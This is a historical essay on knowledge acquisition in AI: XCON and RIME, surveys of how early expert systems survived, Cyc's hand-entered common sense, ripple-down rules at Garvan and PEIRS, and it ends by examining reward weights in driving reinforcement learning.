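As a remedy, Digital began to rewrite XCON in a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". In the old program, much of the reasoning about what to do next was hidden in the conditions of rules and in the way one rule set up another. RIME explicitly assigned each rule to a part of the configuration task and to a stage in making a decision there, such as proposing possible steps, rejecting some or carrying one out. Maintainers adding a rule then knew where to look for the rules that competed with it, instead of having to search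 thousands. (Clancey had separated strategy from medical facts in NEOMYCIN for a similar reason.) Digital also divided the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise in part of the product range, which had become too complex for any one person.

In 1987, while Digital was still writing the new version of XCON, Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential to make the system easier to maintain. They could judge whether the language ought to help, but there was no record yet of how much work several years of changes would take. The assessment was not entirely independent, because Bachant, one of the assessors, had worked on RIME. The title of her 1988 chapter, cited in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, describes RIME as preliminary work toward a knowledge-acquisition tool. Acquiring knowledge and maintaining it had therefore become largely the same job for Digital.

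RIME's structure could make it easier to find the right place for a change and to predict its effects. It could not reduce the number of new products. Nor is a stable product line any guarantee of stable rules, as Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, pointed out: a rule base may never settle even when its subject does, because experts keep finding one more important correction. Menzies concluded that knowledge engineers should shift their attention from acquiring knowledge to maintaining it. (Ripple-down rules, which attach each correction to the case that prompted it, were another answer to the same problem.)

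### How other early systems fared

XCON was unusually large and valuable, so it might be a poor guide to expert systems in general. The best evidence on how other systems fared comes from *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995), which followed up by telephone on an important subset of the commercial systems in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

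People had reported these systems as successes, so the survival rate for all expert systems was probably lower. A more favorable count, *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, found records of 440 in use, but it relied on publications, and an article written soon after a system goes into service can't show whether anyone is using it five years later.

Gill found that most of the short-lived systems had met their technical and economic objectives. The losses seemed to come mainly from what Gill called managerial issues: users did not accept a system, its developers left, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed.

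This is good evidence that most early systems were not abandoned because they gave bad advice. It is weaker evidence against the knowledge acquisition problem, because two of the four causes may be that problem in another form. Losing a developer ends a system mainly when nobody else understands the rules well enough to change them, and the handover to maintenance is difficult for the same reason. Digital faced both problems when Carnegie Mellon gave up R1, and it kept the system running by paying for a year of learning and a team of 12. A company with a less valuable system might have stopped maintaining it, and a survey could then have recorded the cause as managerial.

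The other two causes are harder to explain in this way. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, describe eight long-lived systems they had helped develop at Nokia. One of these, DXCON, configured telephone exchanges, roughly as XCON configured computers. Staff used it for several hundred deliveries, mostly by modifying earlier configurations. They stopped when the fixed-exchange business declined, so better rules would not have saved it.

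Two of the other Nokia systems did have trouble with their rules. For RFT, a tool for designing radio circuits, its developers tried to collect design rules from experienced engineers for less experienced ones to use. A prototype was fairly easy to build, but updating the rules became a problem, and only the graphical interface survived. MATIAS, which analysed applications for farm loans at a Finnish bank, had a few thousand rules. Most of its knowledge was already in written regulations and loan policies, so its developers largely avoided the difficulty of getting experts to say what they knew, but the rules were still hard to check and maintain. The bank used MATIAS anyway, which fits Gill's finding that technical problems alone did not usually end a system's use.

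A British survey found maintenance much less of a burden. In *Expert systems in UK business*, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins called it a serious responsibility but "far less onerous" than for large programs in COBOL, the language of much business software. They approached 15 organisations that seemed likely to have interesting experience, and did not intend the survey to be representative. Most of the systems they found were small, typically taking between three person-months and two person-years to build. Their comparison is therefore between small rule bases and large conventional programs, and does not conflict with Digital's experience of 6,200 rules. They also warned that a large application is not simply a small one that has grown and that its builders must design it as large from the start, whereas XCON had grown from a three-month prototype.

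### Knowledge, management or the market

Founders and employees of expert-system companies met at the Computer History Museum in 2018 and disagreed about why their industry had declined. Feigenbaum recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what message to take back to the United States. The answer was "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Reid Smith, who had worked at the oilfield company Schlumberger, suggested that vendors had sold tools for reasoning with knowledge when most of the work was in obtaining it.

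Other participants blamed the businesses. Feigenbaum also thought the companies had failed to attract first-rate managers, and IntelliCorp, which he helped found, went through several chief executives in a few years. Brad Allen of Inference, another vendor, said government money and early adopters had given the companies a false idea of demand. Paul Harmon, who had followed the industry in a newsletter, argued that there had never been much of a market for large expert systems and that three decades had not produced one, but several of the founders flatly disagreed.

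Much of this argument concerns why companies failed, whereas Gill had studied why individual systems fell out of use. A vendor could fail even if its customers' systems worked well. Denny Brown described a program that Teknowledge built to detect fraud and mismanagement at car dealerships for GMAC, the finance company of General Motors. Shortly before the trial version was ready, a dealership's bankruptcy cost GMAC $8 million. When the team ran the program on the dealership's earlier accounts, it detected the trouble in records from months before the bankruptcy. By Brown's account, the program had earned back twice its cost before GMAC deployed it. But building such systems took graduates with master's degrees in AI from Stanford, and the small supply of such people made the business hard to expand. The difficulty of acquiring knowledge would therefore have limited the vendor even though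 the customer was satisfied.

Burton Grad, the moderator, objected that large conventional programs are also very difficult to write, yet the software industry had found methods for writing them. Difficulty alone therefore cannot explain why the expert-system industry failed to grow as the software industry did. Earlier in the meeting, Doug Lenat had suggested that expert-system companies went to customers too early and should first have made better tools for building expert systems, like Davis's TEIRESIAS. TEIRESIAS is a doubtful example, because MYCIN's own specialists never routinely used all of it.

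Harmon's account of what happened to some of the vendors better supports the knowledge explanation. They moved into "business rules", helping banks and government bodies turn their procedures into rules that a computer could enforce. The technology was much the same, but the procedures were already in manuals and rulebooks, and Harmon called this a very easy kind of knowledge to capture. Rule-based programs did have a market when nobody had to draw the rules out of an expert. The work still took a lot of people, and Harmon recalled that Wells Fargo had a team of about 300 working on its rules.

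## Cyc: writing down common sense by hand

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down knowledge that, unlike a bank's business rules, is in no manual because everyone already has it. For example, people must be awake to eat, and their noses are usually visible but their hearts are not. The project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), began at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and continued from the mid-1990s at a company called Cycorp. Its premise was that expert systems were brittle because they lacked everyday knowledge, and that one team could enter this knowledge once for all later programs to share.

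### Why expert systems break at the edges

The standard example is a medical expert system that concludes from laboratory results that a man is pregnant. Its rules link the results to pregnancy, but none of them limits pregnancy to women. Compton, Preston and colleagues repeat the story in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* but suspect that it is apocryphal. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper from the Cyc team, makes a similar point about a program for skin diseases. Nothing in such a program rules out a rusty car as a patient unless someone adds a rule such as "Inanimate objects don't get diseases".

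John McCarthy (1989), in *Expert Systems and Mathematical Logic*, gave an example from MYCIN, a real expert system. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. McCarthy thought MYCIN worked reasonably well for users who had common sense and understood its limits, since a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

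Lenat and colleagues argued that people cope with surprises by falling back on more general knowledge, or on analogies with distant subjects. A doctor with no specific remedy, for example, might think of the disease as an enemy and try to contain it. A large store of everyday knowledge would give programs the same fallback. It would also make new knowledge easier to add, because someone entering facts about tigers could copy the store's existing knowledge about lions and change what differs. Lenat therefore expected such a store to relieve both brittleness and the knowledge acquisition problem.

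Compton and colleagues objected that expert systems also make stupid mistakes inside their own specialty. A practical system faces a huge number of combinations of data, and no expert reviews them all. When asked about combinations they have never seen, experts speculate. McCarthy's cholera case arguably supports this objection, because the danger of losing fluids is medical knowledge that MYCIN's specialists could have supplied. Even in the pregnancy story, common sense would only rule out the wrong answer. The right answer might be a tumour, since some tumours in men produce the hormone that pregnancy tests detect. Common sense could at best fill some of the gaps in an expert system's knowledge.

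### Entering the knowledge

The team began with encyclopedia articles, but mainly wanted the knowledge the articles left out. The first article was a short entry on coke, the fuel made from coal. After encoding its stated facts, the team listed what its author had assumed readers knew, such as that burning a fuel usually consumes it. The article did not explain why anyone would turn coal into coke, so readers had to infer that the product was worth more than the ingredients. The team was surprised at how often common sense involved economics and human motives.

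Simple sentences could be hard to encode. "Grebes have small wings" might mean small compared with a metre stick, with the rest of the bird, or with the wings of other water birds. The team found six possible meanings and provided a separate way to record each. The intended meaning was that grebes have smaller wings relative to their bodies than is typical for water birds.

Later, Cycorp's staff, whom it called ontologists, searched random texts for places where a writer relied on the reader's knowledge. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse that someone led into a barn "while its head was still wet". The head must be the horse's, but if "roof" replaced "head", the roof must be the barn's. An ontologist would note that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then generalise as far as the statement stayed normally true, perhaps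 to "animals have heads".

Generalising saved the team a lot of work. To tell Cyc that a moose is not a mouse, they could have entered a separate rule for every pair of animals and plants, but 10,000 common types would have required about 100 million rules. Instead, they gave Cyc the standard biological classification and one rule saying to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

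The ontologists wrote each assertion in a formal language called CycL. In words, one assertion is "People love their children." In logical notation it is

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big((\text{is-a}(x,\text{Person}) \wedge \text{parent}(x,y)) \Rightarrow \text{loves}(x,y)\big)$$

Here ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies", so the formula means that every person who has a child loves that child. Lenat and Marcus use it to work out whether someone watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. Further assertions state that a daughter is a child, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that learning of a loved one's accomplishment makes people happy, and that happy people smile. The program assumes that the parent is not smiling, derives a contradiction, and can then print the chain of steps as its explanation. The answer is a strong argument and not a proof,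 because each assertion is only normally true.

Writing such assertions also meant taking positions on old philosophical questions. Copeland (1997), in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, called many of the team's answers hasty. Cyc treated a substance such as gold as the set of all pieces of it, but a company can own the manufacturing rights to a substance, and it makes no sense to own such rights to a set. Lenat defended the team's approach on practical grounds, saying they wanted several partial theories that together handled the common cases, not one correct theory of substance or time.

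### Contradictions, probabilities and speed

An assertion that is true in one situation may be false in another. People can usually see each other's noses, but not in total darkness. Cyc handled this by putting assertions into contexts, or microtheories, each with its own assumptions. The assertion about noses belonged to a context in which there was enough light and the people could see. Before using it in another context, the program had to account for any assumptions that the new context did not share. When an ontologist entered an assertion that contradicted an existing one, a software tool flagged the conflict, and the ontologist worked out in which contexts each was true. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

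Cyc at first attached a certainty factor to every assertion, as MYCIN had done. Lenat explained in 1995 that the team gave this up because builders were adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule slightly outweigh another. (MYCIN's developers had argued over factors of 0.05.) With dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, the scheme became unmanageable. Cyc instead treated most assertions as true by default, and an ontologist could mark one assertion as less likely than another. To answer a question, the program collected arguments for and against each answer and generally preferred the more specific ones. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, it would conclude that a Spaniard living in Vitoria probably speaks Basque.

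CycL could express almost anything a person might say, but this made general logical reasoning extremely slow. Cyc therefore relied on specialised programs for particular kinds of problem. One of them stored chains of locations in advance, so it could look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of reasoning from city to state to planet. Cyc had 20 such programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until around 2013, when the team switched it off after noticing that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and run out of time.

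The problem of elicitation returned with the specialised programs, because the team still had to ask experts how they thought even after entering the facts. When Cyc gave right answers too slowly in a new application, the team showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. The experts' explanations often led to another specialised program.

### Forecasts and costs

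Lenat planned for people to write about a million assertions by hand, after which Cyc would know enough to learn mainly by reading. He expected this shift to begin in the mid-1990s. In 1990, Lenat and Guha argued that the project might conclude within five years. By 1995 Cyc had its million assertions, after about 100 person-years of work, and Lenat wrote that it was approaching the shift.

The transition had still not happened more than twenty years after the expected date. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a Cycorp representative said the company still interviewed subject experts and studied documents to load knowledge into Cyc for each customer. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus reported tens of millions of hand-written assertions and 2,000 person-years of work. Software tools had made entry faster, but a person still checked every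 assertion. The best available estimate of the cost is $200 million for about 30 million assertions, from an essay by Yuxi Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025).

On these figures, an assertion cost roughly $7. A person-year of work produced about 10,000 assertions before 1995 and about 15,000 afterwards, so entry sped up only modestly. These rates are crude, since one general assertion can replace a million specific ones, and Lenat considered the exact count misleading. Still, they suggest that the number of assertions Cyc needed was a bigger problem than the labour of entering each one. In 1986 Lenat had estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, probably twice that. The labour was close to the higher figure, but the number of assertions was many times larger than expected.

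The original plan was to judge how close the project was to completion by how many new common-sense concepts each encyclopedia article required. In 1985 an average article required dozens. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new concept for every ten articles. They also planned to speed up entry with a large staff of lightly trained people, and warned that continued failure to make good use of them could be fatal to the project. But experiments with larger teams generally lowered total output, because the work became less coherent and reporting chains grew longer.

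### Competing verdicts

Near the end of his life, Lenat still supported Cyc's approach but conceded, with Marcus, that its knowledge was "often not deep and broad enough" and that it conversed less well than ChatGPT. They valued its ability to show every step of an argument and the source of each fact. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for causal chains that could explain correlations between patients' mutations and their diseases. One chain of about ten steps led from a mutation to early osteoporosis and also predicted a raised vitamin D level, which researchers could check in the patient data.

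Liu judged that Cyc had failed, because the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it a "catastrophic failure", blaming its endless need for more data and its inability to develop on its own. Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, called it a "magnificent experiment" but concluded that logic alone was not an adequate framework for describing the world. If he is right, entering knowledge faster would not have been enough. Cyc's 1,100 specialised programs, which exist because general reasoning in logic was too slow, give his view some support.

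Marcus's *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* placed Cyc between success and failure and pointed out that very few AI companies survive for 40 years. Customers did find uses for Cyc. The company told MIT Technology Review that Cyc had spotted a possible case of insider dealing when an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) advertised Cyc to businesses as an alternative to machine learning, which needs large amounts of training data and cannot explain its results.

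Commercial survival shows that customers found the service worth paying for, but not that they valued it for its common sense. Liu argued that the known applications used standard methods for building expert systems and combining databases, similar to those other companies sold. The insider-dealing case needed an everyday assumption, but a programmer could have written that one rule without the millions of others in Cyc.

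The 1985 plan had proposed a more direct test, connecting Cyc to existing expert systems and measuring how much they improved. Public results of this kind could have shown whether missing common sense caused the expert systems' brittleness. Liu complained that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks, and outsiders had difficulty examining it. Wolfram never managed to use it, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc may have had a lukewarm reception because it was a closed system. But the computer scientist Ken Forbus told Marcus that his group had used Cyc's representations for decades, and that Cyc was the first demonstration that symbolic methods could capture significant portions of common sense.

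### Everyday knowledge from text

Lenat thought a program would need a large stock of common sense before it could learn much from reading. He gave the example of a sentence saying that police arrested demonstrators because "they" feared violence. Here "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Only someone who knows about police and demonstrators can tell which is meant, and Lenat did not believe that a program could work it out from statistics about words.

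Language models acquired much of this knowledge without anyone entering it. In training, a model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more likely. Predicting what follows a sentence about fear or violence is easier if those numbers capture how police and demonstrators usually behave. Writers rarely state that people must be awake to eat, but they describe people waking up and then having breakfast, which affects which continuations are likely. Cyc's ontologists had searched texts for the same unstated assumptions and written them out one by one.

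Lenat and Marcus doubted that this was enough. They reported that ChatGPT had described Romeo's suicide and then answered that there was no way to know whether Romeo dies during the play. Models now routinely get such questions right, but Lenat and Marcus's other criticism still applies, because a model's everyday knowledge is not a list of assertions that someone can inspect, trace to a source or correct one at a time. They hoped to combine the two approaches by having language models translate text into CycL for Cyc to check. An early attempt with GPT-3 looked nearly right at first, but its translation of "Did you touch a blue object" mistakenly made the date the subject of "touch".

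A language model grader uses background knowledge to interpret a reward designer's written criteria, but it does not necessarily add a criterion that the designer forgot.

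## Garvan-ES1 and ripple-down rules: correcting the system case by case

Unlike Cyc's team, who entered knowledge long before any program needed it, Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney came to add a rule only when a program had got a case wrong. They developed this method, ripple-down rules, after years of maintaining Garvan-ES1, an expert system at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research. Garvan-ES1 interpreted thyroid tests and added a comment to each laboratory report to help the patient's doctor decide what to do. According to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), it was among the first four medical expert systems in routine use, and its developers maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989.

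### Why Garvan-ES1 was hard to maintain

Garvan-ES1 had an easier job than XCON. It produced about 6,000 interpretations a year, chose among about sixty diagnoses, and dealt with the thyroid gland, which does not change as computer models do. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it still grew to about 650 rules and became difficult to maintain, with only about two new rules added a day. This system prompted the observation, which Menzies passed on, that experts always find one more essential correction.

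Gaines and Compton blamed interactions between rules, as XCON's maintainers had. Compton and his colleague Bob Jansen looked for an earlier cause in what experts say when asked for a rule.

In *Diabetes expert systems*, Compton and Jansen (1990) concluded that experts justify why a decision is correct but never report how they reached it. The justification varies markedly with the context in which they give it. It is accurate and adequate in that context, but problems arise when a knowledge engineer enters it as a rule for every case.

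An expert who identifies an animal as a toad might point to its short back legs when asked why it is not a frog, and to its croak when asked why it is not a leopard. Both are good answers, but neither necessarily describes how the expert recognised the toad. If a knowledge engineer turned the first answer into the rule "if the back legs are short, conclude toad", the rule would misidentify every other animal with short back legs. The expert assumed that the animal resembled a frog, because the question was about frogs.

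The evidence for this view came from watching experts at the Garvan Institute. As Richards describes it, they typically looked at a case, made a recommendation and then, if prompted, named some features that accounted for it. "Never" is a strong conclusion to draw from observations made during maintenance. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* discusses the broader theory that descriptions people give in advance matter less than knowledge they develop by dealing with the problem at hand, and calls for an experiment to test whether tools such as ripple-down rules are an effective response.

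However, the method doesn't depend on the strong claim. Experts may sometimes recall their reasoning well and leave out only what the situation makes obvious. A rule based on what they say would still be safest in the situation where they said it.

### How the method works

In their simplest form, ripple-down rules form a tree, and each case follows one path to one conclusion. The program starts from a default conclusion, which in a pathology laboratory is usually that the results need no comment. It then tests rules in order until one applies. If that rule has exceptions, the program tests those next, and an exception that applies overrides the rule above it. The last rule to apply gives the conclusion.

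When the program reaches a wrong conclusion, the expert states the right one, and the program retrieves the case that prompted the faulty rule, called the rule's cornerstone case. The expert compares it with the new case and picks one or more features that distinguish them. The program then adds a new rule, with those features as its conditions, as an exception to the faulty rule and stores the new case as the new rule's cornerstone. In the original form of the method, nobody edits or deletes old rules.

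Richards illustrates this with five animals that arrive one after another. The table shows one way the expert could deal with them.

| Case | Recorded features | Answer before correction | Rule the expert adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | croaks, reproduces in water | none | If it croaks, it is a frog |
| Leopard | growls, has black spots, suckles its young | none | Otherwise, if it has black spots, it is a leopard |
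| Toad | croaks, has black spots and short back legs, reproduces in water | frog | Exception to the frog rule: if its back legs are short, it is a toad |
| Tiger | growls, has stripes, suckles its young | none | Otherwise, if it has stripes, it is a tiger |
| Panther | is black with black spots, suckles its young | leopard | Exception to the leopard rule: if it is black, it is a panther |

The toad croaks, so the program calls it a frog and never reaches the leopard rule. The expert compares the toad with the stored frog. Both croak and reproduce in water, but short back legs and black spots distinguish the toad, and the expert chooses the legs as the condition for an exception to the frog rule. The program still classifies the stored frog correctly because its record does not satisfy the exception. It also still classifies the leopard correctly, since the leopard does not croak and the program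 never tests the exception on it. Short back legs now indicate a toad only among animals that croak, which is the context in which the expert gave them as a reason.

The panther rule also depends on its position in the tree. The full rule is that an animal is a panther if it does not croak, has black spots and is black. The expert supplied only the last condition, and the other two come from the tree.

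Corrections to the thyroid rules worked in the same way. In one case that Gaines and Compton describe, two hormone measurements were low and a third was high, and the program gave diagnosis 11 instead of the correct diagnosis, 15. They list three relevant differences between this patient's record and the cornerstone case, including that the new record marked the patient as sick. The expert could have written a narrow rule requiring all three differences, but required only that the patient be marked as sick. The program cannot determine how general a rule should be, so the expert has to judge.

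A new exception can change the conclusion only for cases that would otherwise have ended at the rule it corrects. The expert therefore has to consider only that rule and its stored case, whereas XCON's maintainers had to work out what many other rules might have done before theirs fired. An exception can still introduce errors. If the expert had distinguished the toad from the frog by its black spots, the program would have misclassified every spotted frog it had been identifying correctly as a toad. The stored frog has no spots, so it would not have revealed the mistake. Compton and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. Brian Gaines had suggested a remedy early on: store every case the system had seen and check each new rule against all of them.

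### PEIRS and its successors

When the Sydney researchers rebuilt Garvan-ES1 with ripple-down rules, its 650 or so complicated rules became about 550 simpler ones, and the rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour. Some of this gain may have come from rebuilding a system whose subject the developers already knew well.

PEIRS was a harder test because it was a new system. It added interpretations to chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital from around 1990. Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, report that it went into routine use with about 200 rules and had grown to about 1,800 by the time they wrote. A pathologist with no training in programming or knowledge engineering added all of them. The project needed an engineer only at the beginning, to decide how to represent the data.

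MYCIN's specialists had used TEIRESIAS less, probably in part because adding a rule to MYCIN required them to know more about the existing rules. PEIRS determined where each new rule went, and the pathologist only had to say how two patients differed.

Later commercial systems grew much larger. Richards reports that by 2009, 14 laboratories had built about 100 rule bases with Labwizard, a Pacific Knowledge Systems product, and had processed about 30 million patient reports. Experts took about one minute on average to add a rule, even in rule bases with thousands of rules. The method also spread outside medicine, where the supermarket chain Tesco used a system with hundreds of thousands of rules to manage product information.

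Compton's *Ripple Down Rules* describes a laboratory whose pathologists built more than 16,000 rules as a minor extension of their normal duties. At a minute each, that is about 270 hours, or roughly seven weeks' work for one person. Digital needed a department to maintain XCON's 6,200 rules. This comparison understates the work behind the pathologists' system, because the minute covers only writing the rule. Someone also has to notice that a conclusion is wrong, and in these laboratories pathologists were already checking the reports before they went out. The method would cost more in an organisation that had to hire experts to read the output.

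Pacific Knowledge Systems logged what its users did, and *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) found from these logs that experts went on adding knowledge for years, even though each correction took little effort. Researchers now revise rubrics in a similar way, in response to the answers they observe. Unlike the blood tests that the earlier rules interpreted, however, these answers change in response to the rubric, because the policy is being trained on it.

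As users came to trust the rules, they could stop checking some of the reports. Beamtree (2023), which sells a ripple-down rules system called RippleDown, examined 7.5 million reports that 12 laboratories had processed between April and September 2011 using 185 rule bases. The rules let 85.4% of the reports go out without a manual check. They held back reports with patterns of results that the system did not recognise or that a pathologist had decided someone should look at. The 85.4% figure measures how much checking the laboratories saved, but does not directly measure how many of the released reports were correct. Like most figures on ripple-down rules, it comes from people who developed or sold them.

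### Experts and learning programs on the same cases

For a more direct test of accuracy, researchers divided 9,514 thyroid cases into 8,000 for building rules and 1,514 for testing them. Rules written by an expert misdiagnosed 2.8% of the test cases. ID3, a program that learns a decision tree from labelled examples, misdiagnosed 2.71%. Induct, Gaines's program for learning ripple-down rules automatically, misdiagnosed 2.31%, about seven fewer cases than the expert's rules.

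A learning program could therefore match the expert on this task if it had thousands of correctly diagnosed cases. Somebody has to supply those diagnoses, and Richards argues that ripple-down rules save work here because experts label cases and write rules in one step. Richards also cites an experiment on sorting sentences from scientific papers. Writing the rules took a small fraction of the time needed to label the sentences for a learning program, and the rules did far better than the programs trained on the labels.

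While adding rules at St Vincent's, the expert also introduced features that the records had not distinguished. Some were new ranges on an existing measurement, which a learning program could have found with enough cases. Others were concepts absent from the data, so no program could have learned them from a fixed set of cases.

Good rules depend on the expert's sense of which differences between cases matter, not on the tree structure alone. Kang and colleagues tested this by replacing the expert with a program, which let them build the same rule base many times. When the program used rules Induct had learned to guide its choice of distinguishing features, the results were about as accurate as Induct's own, but they were worse when it chose features at random.

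Gaines and Compton proposed combining the two methods. Experts would write rules at first, when there were few cases and nobody was sure which features were relevant, and a learning program would take over more of the work as cases accumulated. Richards describes an email sorter that combined them differently. Its handwritten rules were more precise than its learned rules but covered fewer messages. The sorter tried the handwritten rules first and used the learned ones for the remaining messages, which worked better overall.

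Rules learned from data still needed upkeep. Gaines and Compton split 43,472 thyroid cases, dating from late 1979 to early 1990, into eight equal blocks by date. They used Induct to learn rules from each block and tested those rules on the next block. The error rate varied from 3.79% to 8.15%. Rules from the first block were wrong on 0.52% of the cases they were learned from, but on 12.27% of the cases in the last block. The worst period was around 1984, when the hospital changed its procedures as work on the expert system began, and a better way of acquiring the original rules would not have prevented this.

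### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

An expert can correct only the mistakes that someone notices. If the experts stop reading most of the reports, a program needs to flag cases that might be beyond its competence, and MYCIN and R1 had no general way to do this. The Cyc project tried to solve this problem by giving programs common sense. Compton and colleagues used a much simpler method, in which the program kept a record of the data it had processed.

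For each path through the tree, the program stored every value that each feature had taken in earlier cases, or the range of values if the feature was a number. If a new case followed the same path but had a value outside this record, the program gave its conclusion with a warning. Suppose every patient the program had classified as pregnant was a woman. The first man classified as pregnant would set off a warning, even though nobody had written a rule that men cannot become pregnant. The warning would not supply the right diagnosis, but a pathologist would look at the case.

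In the first trial, an expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. Throughout the rebuilding, the program gave a warning on every case it got wrong. It also gave needless warnings on about 40% of cases, but this was still better than having to check every case, as is normally required while a system is being built. The expert said that most of the needless warnings were easy to dismiss and that rules could suppress them. For example, a high level of the hormone TSH is a sign of an underactive thyroid, so the highest level yet seen is no reason to doubt that diagnosis.

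A larger trial used 21,822 thyroid cases and a simulated expert that corrected every error. The program gave no warning for 8% of its errors. In a more realistic version, the expert corrected only the errors that had set off a warning, and the share without a warning was 14%. About half of these occurred because the expert had not added a rule that the case needed. The program made few errors overall, so those without a warning amounted to only 0.4% of all cases. Needless warnings fell to about 15%.

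The researchers also examined the 47 errors that the program missed when the simulated expert corrected everything. In nearly all of them, the patient had several results that were each only slightly abnormal. The program checked each feature separately and found no new values, so it missed that the combination meant something different. The method did worse on tic-tac-toe, where it missed 28% of errors, because the significance of a mark in one square depends entirely on the others. Compton and colleagues considered recording pairs or larger combinations of values but expected this to produce more needless warnings.

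The warnings also depended on keeping a separate record for each path through the tree. When the program kept one record for each conclusion instead, it missed 52% of its errors on the thyroid data. Several paths can lead to the same diagnosis for different reasons, so a value that is strange on one path can go unnoticed in a combined record because it is ordinary on another. The researchers therefore doubted that the technique would help much in conventional expert systems, where many rules may lead to one conclusion.

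### Features, repetition and tasks with several parts

Laboratory reports suit ripple-down rules unusually well. In *Ripple down rules*, Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992) noted that the most successful medical expert systems seemed to be the ones that interpreted laboratory data. Each case arrives as a list of measurements with a patient's details, so an expert can usually point to something definite. The method makes it much easier to say which recorded features matter, but someone must still decide at the outset which features to record and how to prepare them. PEIRS, for instance, needed special functions to handle tests repeated over time. If two patients have identical records but different diagnoses, the expert cannot write a rule to separate them until somebody adds a feature or collects more data.

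With ripple-down rules, an expert may also have to enter the same knowledge more than once, because an exception corrects only one rule and the same mistake may occur elsewhere in the tree. The expert who rebuilt Garvan-ES1 needed 550 rules with 731 conditions in total. Induct, working from the complete set of cases, accounted for the same data with 174 rules and 478 conditions. The handwritten version was about 50% larger by number of conditions, which Gaines and Compton considered the fairer measure.

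Repetition gets worse when each case needs several conclusions, as a laboratory report often does. If the expert in the animal example later wanted the program to give the class, "amphibian" or "mammal", as well as the animal's name, the simple tree would need ten rules instead of five. Researchers developed a version that follows every applicable path, so it can give several conclusions at once and needs only eight rules. The expert then has to make sure that a new rule excludes all the stored cases that could reach it. There may be many, but experts usually produced a precise enough rule after comparing the new case with two or three. The same wrong conclusion can now arise on more than one path, but commercial versions add the extra corrections automatically.

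An obvious way to avoid repetition is to define a concept once and let many rules refer to it. Researchers tried this with nested ripple-down rules, in which each concept has its own tree and other trees can use its conclusions. Richards reports that the rules became harder to keep consistent, since changing one concept could change others that relied on it. This was the problem of interaction again. Ripple-down rules are easy to change largely because they share so little, and that seems to make some repetition unavoidable.

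The same problem explains why the method works better for classification than for construction tasks such as configuring a computer. A diagnosis requires only one pass through the tree. The parts of a configuration depend on one another, so a program normally has to add each decision to its description of the problem before making the next. A new exception might change an early decision and send old cases along different paths later, even if the expert had carefully written it to exclude the stored case.

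Compton and colleagues proposed storing partly finished cases with the rules, so that an expert could check each stage as well as the final answer. Later researchers used repeated passes to choose the settings for a method of chemical analysis. But when Richards and Compton applied ripple-down rules to a standard test problem, assigning people to rooms, the number of combinations that the rules had to cover exploded.

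## Hand-designed rewards for driving and robot control

In driving, as in configuring a computer, each decision changes the situation for the next one, and ripple-down rules worked poorly on such tasks. With reinforcement learning, an engineer scores what happens on the road instead of writing down the decisions, but still has to list the features and choose a weight for each, and the weights have proved harder to specify.

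### From features to a total

A typical current reward, from *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), has four parts. At each time step the car earns points for distance covered along the lane and for speed, and loses points for straying from the lane's centre. At the end it gets a bonus for completing the route or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, lists eleven reward terms, including comfort, reversing and time taken. In the fuller of its two versions, the largest weight, 3.0 for a collision, is 120,000 times the smallest, 0.000025 for each time step.

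Each pair of weights sets an exchange rate, such as how many metres of progress make up for one jolt. People rarely have to state such rates. The algorithm also maximises the total reward over a whole drive, so a small but frequent reward can outweigh a large one-time penalty.

Suppose an engineer gives 1 point for every 100 metres of progress, 10 for arriving, −0.1 for each hard brake and −20 for a collision. A collision costs as much as two kilometres of progress earn, which may look severe. On a 10-kilometre trip with ten hard brakes, the totals are:

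| Outcome | Progress | Braking | Arrival | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 100 | −1 | 10 | 0 | 109 |
| Crashes halfway | 50 | −1 | 0 | −20 | 29 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

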